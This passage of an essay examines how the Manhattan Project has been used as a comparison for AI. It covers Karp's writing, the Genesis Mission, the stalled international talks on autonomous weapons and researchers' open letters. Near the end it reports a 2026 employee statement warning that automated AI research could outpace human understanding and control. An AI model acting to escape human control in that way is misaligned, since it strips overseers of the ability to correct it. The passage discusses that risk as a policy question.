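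The essay ends in 1939 with Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. Karp writes that the bomb's "raw power and strategic potential" prompted the letter, and he never mentions Germany. But Szilard and Einstein wrote because they feared a German bomb. Leaving out that fear turns the episode into a general lesson that scientists should take any powerful technology to their government. Neither man drew that lesson. Szilard petitioned against the bomb's use six years later, and Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would not have lifted a finger if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

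Fortune (2023) described Karp as the latest of many people, Nolan among them, to compare AI with nuclear weapons. By then, a listener could tell very little from the comparison about what the speaker wanted. Nolan wanted developers of a dangerous technology to answer for how people use it, while Karp thought developers who refused to build it were failing in their duty.

### A reply from someone who agreed with him

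Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wide use of AI, replied within days in *No, We Aren't in an Oppenheimer Moment for AI*. She accepted both of Karp's main recommendations. She thought the United States should keep developing AI, because its adversaries would not stop, and that technology companies should work more closely with the government. But she thought the comparison with the bomb was a bad reason for either.

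Omaar's main objection was that a bomb has only two outcomes. If it goes off, it causes a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, "the world remains the same". AI has many outcomes, good and bad, often from the same system. A language model that might suggest a way to make a biological weapon can also help design a medicine, and a self-driving vehicle that might kill someone can also carry food into a disaster zone. Governments therefore do not face a single decision to stop or go ahead, and she wanted them to put more effort into spreading the benefits.

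She is right about AI but wrong about the bomb. Nuclear weapons that nobody detonated shaped politics throughout the Cold War, which is what Karp was using Schelling to explain. Her objection works against treating AI only as a weapon, but it doesn't answer the claim that military AI could give one state power over another without any fighting.

Omaar also argued that AI could still do very little, that wide use of self-driving vehicles was probably decades away, and that talk of AI threatening humanity's existence was speculation. Her forecast about vehicles now looks too pessimistic, since driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. Her point about the many uses of AI has held up better, and it is a stronger objection to using the Manhattan Project as a model than she suggested.

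### The Technological Republic

In February 2025 Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, published *The Technological Republic*, which adds a history to the essay's appeal to engineers. They argue that the American state once pursued breakthroughs on the scale of the atomic bomb and the internet, then left the next technologies to the market. Silicon Valley grew up on military work, and for a time after the Second World War one Californian county produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. Silicon Valley companies later turned to shopping, advertising and social media. Karp and Zamiska conclude that the engineering elite has an "affirmative obligation" to take part in defending the nation.

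Karp's essay had described a choice that Americans faced. In a version of the argument that The Free Press published in February 2025, he and Zamiska went further and called on the United States and its allies to launch "a new Manhattan Project" without delay. They wanted it to develop AI for the battlefield, such as swarms of drones that find and kill their targets, and they said that the atomic age was coming to a close. As evidence of neglect, they cited the Pentagon's budget request for 2024, which set aside $1.8 billion of $886 billion for AI, or 0.2 per cent.

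Karp and Zamiska open with the Trinity test, where Oppenheimer reportedly wondered whether so destructive a weapon might help bring lasting peace, which fits his own memory of that morning. They think events largely proved him right because the great powers have not fought one another since, but they credit American military supremacy in general. They leave out close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when avoiding war depended a good deal on luck. They also leave out Oppenheimer's own conclusion that peace required an international body to take control of the bomb away from individual nations.

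The Nation (2025) accused Karp of admiring the bomb as a technical feat and a source of national pride while ignoring its power to end the world, and predicted that his approach would bring Palantir and similar companies billions of dollars of public money. The first charge is a little unfair to Karp, who had quoted Oppenheimer on sin two years earlier, though it fits the essay in The Free Press better. In April 2026 Palantir published a short version of the book. According to Fortune (2026), Karp and Zamiska write in it that disarming Germany after the war was an overcorrection and that Japan's pacifism has outlived its purpose. The Manhattan Project's planners had feared Germany, and the project's bombs were dropped on Japan. Karp now wants both countries to be stronger allies.

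### "Manhattan Project 2"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* (June 2024) that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and that officials would start to ask whether they needed an "AGI Manhattan Project". Within six months, the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The commission's twelve members, who can only advise Congress, approved the report unanimously. One of them, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to Karp.

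The commission recommended that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defence give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders American suppliers must fill first. The commission had the history right on this point, because Groves secured the top wartime priority rating in September 1942, the month he took charge.

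The new administration adopted the phrase early in 2025. Chris Wright, the secretary of energy, visited the laboratory at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project had enriched its uranium. According to WPLN, he said there, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," and added that the United States had to win this race just as it had to win the first. Gibbons dates the remark to February. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was with him. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* says the visit launched a session that brought together more than 1,000 of the department's scientists and OpenAI employees.

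In May the Department of Energy posted the slogan "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN". Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* lists it among the administration's metaphors from the nuclear arms race. In July Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote that the AI race was "the second Manhattan project", according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. The department used the phrase again when it chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for private companies to build data centres and power stations.

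Wright meant something somewhat different from Karp. In March 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025), he said that he hated the expression "AI arms race" because AI could help every nation discover drugs and advance science, though he acknowledged its military uses. He described AI as an "energy-intensive manufacturing industry" that turns electricity into intelligence. He seems to admire the wartime project's huge plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which took most of the money but which most people forget. His department also descends directly from the Manhattan Project, so he was partly talking about its own past. Still, his hatred of the idea of an arms race is hard to reconcile with his description of the work as a new Manhattan Project that the country must win.

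### The Genesis Mission

Trump's executive order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Department of Energy to combine the government's supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models on the data, and use them to speed up research. The order has little to do with weapons or with racing to AGI. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one of them.

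The order set no budget, as Scientific American noted, and it came after federal agencies had made deep cuts to research grants. Much of the order applies only "subject to available appropriations", so Congress has to provide the money. Congress provided most of Groves's money without knowing what it was for.

The Department of Energy signed initial agreements with 24 companies in December 2025, and all 17 national laboratories take part in the Genesis Mission, according to AIP. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) announced nearly 300 projects in July 2026, chosen from applications from all 50 states. In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, listed in its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One team will simulate an experimental fusion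 machine, another will collect the shapes of RNA molecules, and a third will look for better ways to extract rare-earth elements. The department now calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence", though it is a research tool, not the system far smarter than humans that Hinton means by the word.

By the Genesis Mission's first anniversary, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised another $2.5 billion, including computing time and access to their models. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, also reports that both chambers of Congress had rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft allowed about $468 million for work related to the mission. Darío Gil, the mission's director, told her that "we're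 limited" by funding. In an interview with Zhang (2026), published as *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he disputed reports that his office was taking money from other research.

At its peak the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 per cent of American economic output in a year. The same share today would be well over $100 billion, far more than the Genesis Mission has. The largest American technology companies spend more than that each year, mainly on data centres, but they decide for themselves what to build. The administration has also allowed sales of advanced AI chips to China, whereas Groves probably would not have sold uranium to a rival.

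Karp's own book contains a closer precedent for the Genesis Mission. In November 1944 Roosevelt wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, that he saw no reason why the lessons of wartime science could not serve the country in peacetime. The letter led to the system of federal grants that has supported American universities ever since. The Genesis Mission is much more like that system than like Los Alamos, because it spreads 297 projects across many fields.

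### One customer and many products

Dozens of companies and universities worked on the Manhattan Project, but the government was the only customer. It paid them, owned the main plants and took the bombs. Los Alamos produced two designs, both for the same purpose, and nobody outside the government had any use for the bombs.

AI is a general-purpose technology, and the same model can help a military commander, a hospital and a child with homework. Several companies make competing versions and sell them to anyone who pays. The government can become a large customer, but it can't be the only one, and its needs won't determine what the companies build. Karp and Zamiska complain about this, writing that OpenAI was happy to serve consumer goods companies while it barred military use of its models. OpenAI dropped that rule early in 2024.

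Ownership also matters when the maker and the government disagree. In a thought experiment published by a16z, a private company called McBombalds owns the atomic bomb, and the US government calls to buy its two bombs. Oppenheimer replies that he and the board are not comfortable dropping them on Japanese cities. The scene makes corporate scruples look absurd in wartime, though Franck's committee had much the same objection to an attack without warning. The government could ignore the committee because it already owned the bomb. Today an AI company can refuse some military work, and several have done so.

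The commission's recommendation would pay private companies to pursue AGI, but it does not settle who would own the result. Trump's order leaves the secretary of energy to write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets. An AI company that hopes to sell what it discovers is unlikely to give up its patents as DuPont did, so a real Manhattan Project for AI would probably require the state to take over companies or pay them enormous sums.

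Daniel Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, had already warned that the comparison "breaks down rather quickly". In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), he rejected any simple use of the Manhattan Project as a model for AI, but thought the institutions that grew out of it could help. This more modest comparison holds up better than the slogan, and the Genesis Mission relies on those same institutions.

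### No Trinity test

Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of technology and security, has objected that nobody can say when a Manhattan Project for AI is done. The wartime project had an obvious finishing test, since everyone present in the desert on 16 July 1945 would know whether the device had exploded.

The commission's goal is AGI, but its definition of AGI sets two different standards. A system that is "as good as or better than" people in every kind of thinking might only match an ordinary person. The commission also says the system would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is far harder and involves an endless list of tasks. Researchers disagree about how to test for either standard. Oppenheimer's physicists also had hard problems, such as making implosion work, but they could state them exactly.

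The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American science within ten years, according to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*. But there is no agreed measure of scientific productivity, and counting papers would be a poor one now that AI can help write them. FedScoop reported that in early 2026 the department was still working out how to measure success. The order also requires the secretary to revise the list of challenges every year, and the goals have since grown to include quantum computing. The mission as a whole has no clear end point, though single projects may finish, such as a fusion machine that works or fails.

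McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reports that some administration officials also compare the mission to the Apollo programme. Apollo had as clear a test of completion as the bomb project had in Trinity, since the astronauts had to reach the Moon and come home. The Genesis Mission has no such test, though for ordinary research that is not a serious fault. Medical research has none either, and that is no reason for governments to stop funding it.

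The lack of a finish line is a bigger problem for the idea of a race. If nobody can say what winning means, a government can always claim to be behind and never has a reason to slow down. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also argues that a state either has the bomb or doesn't, whereas the military value of AI rises by degrees. A six-month lead might matter a great deal or hardly at all, and it could disappear with the next release.

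The Manhattan Project did not end as neatly as Lin's contrast suggests. Trinity showed that the design worked, but the laboratories stayed open, built more bombs and moved on to the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy exists today partly because the work never stopped. Since the work continued even after such a clear test, a project without one is likely to be harder to stop.

### Would rivals build it anyway?

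Karp's case depends on the claim that America's adversaries "will proceed". This is the replaceability argument applied to nations. Hinton said that somebody else would have done his work, which makes his own choice seem unimportant. Karp's version makes the choice seem more important, because if a rival will build AI weapons anyway, refusing to build them doesn't keep them out of the world but does affect who has them.

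That argument is serious as long as the rival's decision does not depend on one's own. But a rival might build the weapon only because it sees the other side building it, or might not be trying to build one at all. The history of the bomb includes something close to each of these.

Germany decided against a crash programme before the American one was properly under way. In June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), its armaments minister, Albert Speer, and its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers for other arms. Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project that September, so Germany was out of the race for nearly all of the project. Common Dreams made a similar point in reply to the Energy Department's slogan in 2025.

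The Allies did not know this, and their fear was reasonable. German chemists had discovered fission, and *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* points out that scientists in at least six countries soon realised that a bomb was possible. But knowing this did not mean that a country would fund one. Late in 1944 an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. Rotblat had left Los Alamos by the end of that year, but the project continued at full speed. A government that starts a programme because of a rival should keep checking the rival's progress and decide in advance what it will do if the threat turns out to be small.

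The Soviet programme gives Karp's argument its best support. Stalin had a small project running by early 1943 and would probably have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did. If the United States had never built one, the Soviet Union might eventually have been the only country with one. But American actions affected the Soviet programme at every stage. The secrecy that Szilard had wanted helped reveal the American project. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed why and wrote to Stalin. Stalin ordered an all-out effort only after Hiroshima. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium design, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed to Soviet intelligence.

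The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb anyway, but not by August 1949. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists similarly says that the American effort made the bomb arrive sooner. Karp's claim about rivals may justify doing the research and preparing a defence, but it does not by itself justify a crash programme, which can give rivals a reason to start their own and a design to steal.

Some prominent supporters of American AI have opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wrote a paper with Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Fortune (2025) reports that they objected because such a project assumes that rivals will accept American dominance, when a rival might sabotage it instead. Germany and Japan could not have reached Oak Ridge even if they had known its purpose,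 but a hostile state today could find an American data centre in satellite images and hack it.

American officials can monitor China better than Groves could monitor Germany. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so anyone can test them, and analysts can count chips and watch data centres go up. Officials can learn a good deal this way about what China has built, but much less about whether its government has decided to race for AGI. In 1942 the Allies were wrong about what Germany had decided to do, rather than about its physics.

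## The 2024 Vienna conference on autonomous weapons

In April 2024 the Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, opened a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. He asked governments to limit AI weapons, using the phrase "Oppenheimer moment", which Alex Karp had used in July 2023 to ask American engineers to build them.

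Austria hosted the conference, called "Humanity at the Crossroads", in the Hofburg palace on 29 and 30 April 2024. *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* (Klare, 2024) reports that more than 1,000 people took part, including officials from 144 countries. Austria gave the United Nations the same figures and described the event as the largest so far on the subject. More than fifty delegations made statements, including those of the United States, Russia and China, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on the dangers of AI, gave the keynote speech. None of the listed speakers came from a frontier AI company, so the people who heard the Oppenheimer comparison in Vienna were mostly diplomats, lawyers and campaigners.

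### The stalled talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary bombs. A group of government experts had been discussing autonomous weapons under it for ten years. Many of them had come to favour a "two-tier approach", which would ban any autonomous weapon that people cannot keep under control and strictly regulate the rest. The group had also agreed on some principles and, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), confirmed in 2023 that armed forces need control over these weapons to comply with the laws of war.

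But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and Russia and the United States both opposed binding rules. The United States and its allies preferred a voluntary declaration, published in November 2023, which accepted that such weapons had legitimate uses within "a responsible human chain of command and control".

In October 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, called on states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026", according to Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. That December, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on these weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The Assembly expressed concern and asked Guterres for a study, but did not start negotiations.

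States at the Vienna conference broadly agreed that rules were necessary but disagreed about where to negotiate them. Most of the states that spoke wanted a treaty, and many wanted it negotiated in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Klare lists Austria, Brazil, Germany, Mexico and Pakistan among them. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the Geneva process "a dead end". The United States, Britain, Japan, Australia and several others wanted to keep the talks in Geneva.

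### Why these weapons are hard to use lawfully

International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the fullest account of how these rules apply to autonomous weapons. The ICRC is arguing for a treaty, but it clearly explains the difficulty of applying the rules.

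With an ordinary missile, somebody picks the target, time and place, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon picks an area, a period and a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of tank. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect a match, so the user does not know in advance which object it will hit, or exactly when and where. The ICRC therefore believes that the user must judge, when activating the weapon, whether every strike that might follow would be lawful.

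That may be possible for a warship or a radar station, which remains a military target wherever it is. A bus is a target only while it is carrying troops, so a weapon that searches for that kind of bus could destroy it after the soldiers have got off and families have got on.

People are harder still, because their legal status can change within seconds. Nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. But there is no agreed gesture of surrender, and countries disagree even about the white flag. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle can produce much the same sensor readings as one about to raise it. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base.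 Soldiers may attack him if he is stealing for the enemy but not if he is stealing for himself, and no target profile describes that difference.

Proportionality requires weighing the expected harm of a strike against its military gain, and both can change. The harm depends on who is near the target when the weapon strikes, and the gain depends on the state of the battle at that moment. Destroying a radar during an air raid may help a great deal, while destroying an identical one a week later may achieve almost nothing. A commander can estimate both harm and gain for a weapon that operates for ten minutes over open sea, but can only guess for one that operates for a day over a city. The duty to take precautions also requires an attacker to call off a strike that turns out to be unlawful, so someone must be watching and able to intervene.

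The ICRC considers some autonomous weapon designs unlawful wherever an army uses them. It says that if a system keeps learning after launch, or works in ways its user cannot understand or predict, using it amounts to "blind firing".

The ICRC insists in its paper that people remain answerable for every attack, but it sets aside the separate problem of who is responsible for mistakes. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the state may owe compensation, but there may be no individual whom a court could convict. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and both the commander and the engineers, who were nowhere near the battle, intended the weapon to hit a troop carrier. The same problem already arises when an ordinary missile malfunctions. Autonomous weapons would make it more common, and the commander could more plausibly say that he did not choose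 the target.

The ICRC's case is weakest where it claims that only humans can reliably read the context of an act such as surrender. Frightened soldiers also shoot people who are surrendering, and software is improving quickly. If a machine became better than soldiers at recognising surrender, the argument about errors would support using the machine. The argument about responsibility and the moral objection to a machine choosing which people to kill would still apply. Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), and would presumably still think so if they became more accurate.

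The proposed rules would ban only some autonomous weapons, as the ICRC (2026) stresses in a separate advocacy paper. Navies already use automatic guns to shoot down incoming missiles, usually with an operator who watches and can stop them. The ICRC would allow such systems but ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict and weapons that target people.

### Governments in Oppenheimer's role

Schallenberg told the conference in his opening remarks, "This is the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation!" and called for international rules to ensure human control. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* also reports his plea that people, not machines, should decide "who lives and who dies". Klare also quotes his warning that "the preventative window for such action is closing".

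Nolan, who also worried about AI in weapons, had applied the phrase to scientists, and Karp had applied it to engineers. Schallenberg placed the responsibility on governments. According to Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he was appealing to political leaders and stressing that binding rules were urgent. His lesson that states should make the law before the weapons spread did not depend on any scientist's regret.

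Oppenheimer is an odd choice for this role, because he could not make law. The power Schallenberg had in mind belonged in 1945 to Truman and Stimson, and in 1946 to the governments that failed to agree on the Baruch Plan. Austria, a small neutral country, had less power than those governments. It could call a meeting and make an argument, much as Franck's committee could write a report, but the states with the largest weapons programmes could ignore it.

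Austrian diplomats had already campaigned against nuclear weapons. In 2014 they hosted a conference in Vienna on what a nuclear explosion does to people, and three years later 122 states adopted a treaty banning the bomb. No state that has nuclear weapons has joined it. Alexander Kmentt, one of the diplomats behind that campaign, read out the chair's summary at the end of the 2024 conference. For Austria, the Oppenheimer comparison therefore drew on its own diplomatic experience as well as a popular film. Its diplomats knew that a large majority of states could write a treaty without changing what the nuclear powers did.

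The summary uses the phrase slightly differently, to describe a moment when "geopolitical tensions threaten to lead a major scientific breakthrough down a very dangerous path", according to *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons*, an AFP report in Dawn. This fits the history of fission well. Fission was discovered nine months before the war began, and without the war and the fear of Hitler, governments would probably have taken much longer to pay for a bomb. The summary's wording also moves the comparison back from 1945 to 1939, when the discovery was new and no country had yet committed to building a weapon.

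The sentence is evasive, though, about who is to blame. Ministers and companies choose to buy and sell autonomous weapons. A diplomat who hopes to bring Russia and the United States into a treaty has good reasons not to name them, but a summary that blames only tension makes no specific demand of either country. The summary also had no legal force, since a chair's summary only records the host's view of a discussion.

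### The bomb, poison gas and landmines

In the summer of 1945, only one country had the bomb, hardly anyone outside the project knew of it, and everyone who understood the work at Los Alamos knew they were making a weapon. There was also a clear last moment to object, before the plane took off for Hiroshima.

None of this was true of military AI in April 2024. Both sides in Ukraine were using armed drones in enormous numbers. Many cost a few hundred dollars, and some came from small workshops. The Israeli army was using software to help choose targets in Gaza. Much of the technology came from civilian research, and most of the people who taught computers to recognise objects in photographs were not trying to build weapons. Franck's committee could address its warning to one government, whereas a similar committee in 2024 would have needed to write to dozens of governments and many companies.

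Schallenberg could still fairly speak of prevention, because most of what was in use in Ukraine and Gaza falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon that the ICRC and many states accept. Pilots steered most of the Ukrainian drones. Software that keeps a drone locked on to a target its pilot has chosen does not count, and neither does a program that recommends targets for officers to approve. The weapons that the ICRC most wants to ban, those that find and attack people by themselves, were rare, if they were used at all.

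The remaining gap between these weapons and autonomous ones was narrow, however. A drone that can follow a tank its pilot has chosen may need only new software to choose the tank itself, and an officer who approves a computer's recommendations in a few seconds is not exercising much judgement. The world learned of the atomic bomb in a single day, but armies can adopt autonomous weapons gradually through software updates, with no equivalent of the Trinity test to show that they have done so.

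Landmines are a closer precedent than the bomb. A mine that goes off when someone steps on it selects its victim without further human action, so the ICRC calls mines "rudimentary autonomous weapons". They are also cheap, and many countries have made them. States first tried to regulate mines, with a protocol to the Geneva convention in 1980 and a stricter one in 1996 that required fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stayed active. Most governments decided this was not enough. In October 1996 Canada invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban on mines that target people, outside the convention and its consensus rule, and they signed one in December 1997.

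The mine treaty made the weapon disreputable, and the number of people killed and injured by mines fell greatly afterwards. But the treaty failed where armies most wanted mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave because they wanted mines for their own defence.

Chemical weapons are the better precedent for checking compliance. Chemistry, like AI, has uses throughout the economy, and the same plant can produce pesticides or the ingredients of nerve gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore requires states to declare such plants and admit inspectors. Nearly every state has joined, including the great powers. Inspectors can measure a tank of chemicals, but two drones may differ only in their software, which an army could change after the inspectors leave. The monopoly over dangerous materials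 that Oppenheimer's group proposed in 1946 would be even less useful here, because AI has no equivalent of uranium to control.

The history of gas also counts against Schallenberg's main lesson. The ICRC argues that the most successful bans came before armies had used the weapon, citing the bans on exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. But at The Hague in 1899, European powers including Germany and France had promised not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders instead of shells at Ypres in 1915, and both sides used gas for the rest of the war. Early bans seem to help most when the weapon is not very useful. Armies could do without blinding lasers because they had many other ways to disable an enemy. A drone that needs no radio link is much harder to give up, since jamming the link is one of the main defences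 against drones.

### From a treaty by 2026 to more talks

Schallenberg left the Austrian government in March 2025, but Austria continued the campaign. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York the following year. In November 2025, 156 states supported another resolution, according to Asia Times. That vote was in the Assembly's disarmament committee, so the lower number does not show that support had fallen. More important, the United States, which had voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, joined Russia among the five states that voted against.

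Fewer states supported a treaty than these large majorities suggest. A state could vote for the resolutions, which expressed concern and arranged further discussion, without accepting any limit on its own weapons. Halfway through the decisive conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

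By that summer the experts in Geneva had a draft that, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit, required human judgement and control, and set standards for testing. It did not ban weapons that target people, and it no longer included a clause limiting targets to objects such as tanks and warships. The ICRC thought both omissions were serious but still wanted states to base a treaty on the text.

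The timetable had also slipped. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric had wanted a finished treaty by 2026. On 25 August 2026 they appealed to states again, this time asking the convention's review conference, due in November, to decide to begin negotiating one. The ICRC hoped the negotiations would take place in 2027.

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiations on binding rules. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries supported such rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 members did not vote, because they decide by consensus.

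Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the wording changed over the last days of the talks. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main terms were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Supporters of a treaty then made repeated concessions. The protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, a text on the screen still proposed to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and by half past three they had been removed. The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding.

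Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and in his headline he blames both countries equally. But in his account of the final night, he attributes the late objections to Russia, which fits Farge's report that Russian opposition weakened the outcome. The United States seems to have acted earlier and more quietly. He describes the two countries gradually weakening the text together, both that week and in September, when the experts adopted a much weaker version of their report.

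The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the agreement a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted binding rules told Farge that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The agreement commits Russia and the United States to talks with a target date of 2028, but either can still veto the result, so they conceded very little.

States therefore came nowhere near meeting Guterres's target of a treaty by 2026. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), gives 2026 as his deadline for starting negotiations, a much easier target than the one he set in 2023, but states missed that deadline too.

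In the two and a half years after Schallenberg's speech, governments produced resolutions, consultations and a draft, but no binding rule. The window for prevention he described may not have closed entirely. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in a few conflicts, but armies had not yet adopted them widely. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delay was putting civilians at risk.

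Some observers and former military officers now want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, as Canada did with landmines after the 1996 review conference. Around 100 governments could probably agree on a text fairly quickly. It would not bind Russia, the United States or Israel, and signatories would have to decide whether to forgo weapons that a hostile neighbour was free to build.

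## Resignations and open letters: scientists acting together

The AI researchers who have protested from inside their field mostly resemble other Manhattan Project scientists rather than Oppenheimer. Some left, as Rotblat did, and others collected signatures, as Szilard did. Journalists and commentators usually draw the comparison, and the researchers rarely do so themselves. When they do mention nuclear history, they tend to choose something else, such as a chain reaction or a missile treaty.

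### One sentence in May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". More than 350 people had signed it by then, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as well as Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

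The signatories made this nuclear comparison themselves, but only to show how much attention the risk deserved. Someone could sign without thinking that AI works like a bomb or that anyone in 2023 was in Oppenheimer's position. The sentence also made no request of anyone in particular, which is probably why the heads of three competing companies could sign it alongside their critics. Franck's committee, by contrast, had advised the US government on what to do with the atomic bomb.

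About a week later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. The earlier statement may have helped bring this agreement about, but it did not slow the companies whose heads had signed it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

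In February 2026 a company, Anthropic, dissented over the military use of its models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already supplied the military and wanted to continue, but it refused to let them be used for the mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of Trump's order.

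Outside commentators compared Anthropic's refusal with the Franck Report. The objections were similar, since Franck's committee had also worked willingly for the military and opposed a particular use. But the army already owned the bomb when the committee wrote its report, while Anthropic could withhold its product. Anthropic had less leverage than this suggests, because a competitor was ready to supply the Pentagon instead.

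The government's response is closer to Oppenheimer's loss of his clearance in 1954. Both times, officials used a security procedure against someone who had disagreed with them about weapons. But the Pentagon had a serious argument that a contractor that decides which lawful orders its product may be used to carry out is making a decision voters normally leave to elected officials.

### A statement by 1,171 employees

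That July, 1,171 employees of rival companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because competition made it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

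The request was modest, since the signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down but left open whether they should. Some of the employees who signed were very senior, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. It was rather as if Groves had signed Szilard's petition. Their names made the statement harder to ignore, but also raised the question of why people with so much power over the pace of AI were asking the government for help. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, seems to have seen this difficulty. He added a comment that he would like the companies to start voluntarily designing mechanisms for slowing AI before the government got involved.

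Two signatories made nuclear comparisons in their comments. Will Yager of Anthropic wrote that AI, "like splitting the atom", could bring immense benefit and immense risk. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". The comparisons refer to the physics of 1939 and 1942, and neither man mentioned Oppenheimer.

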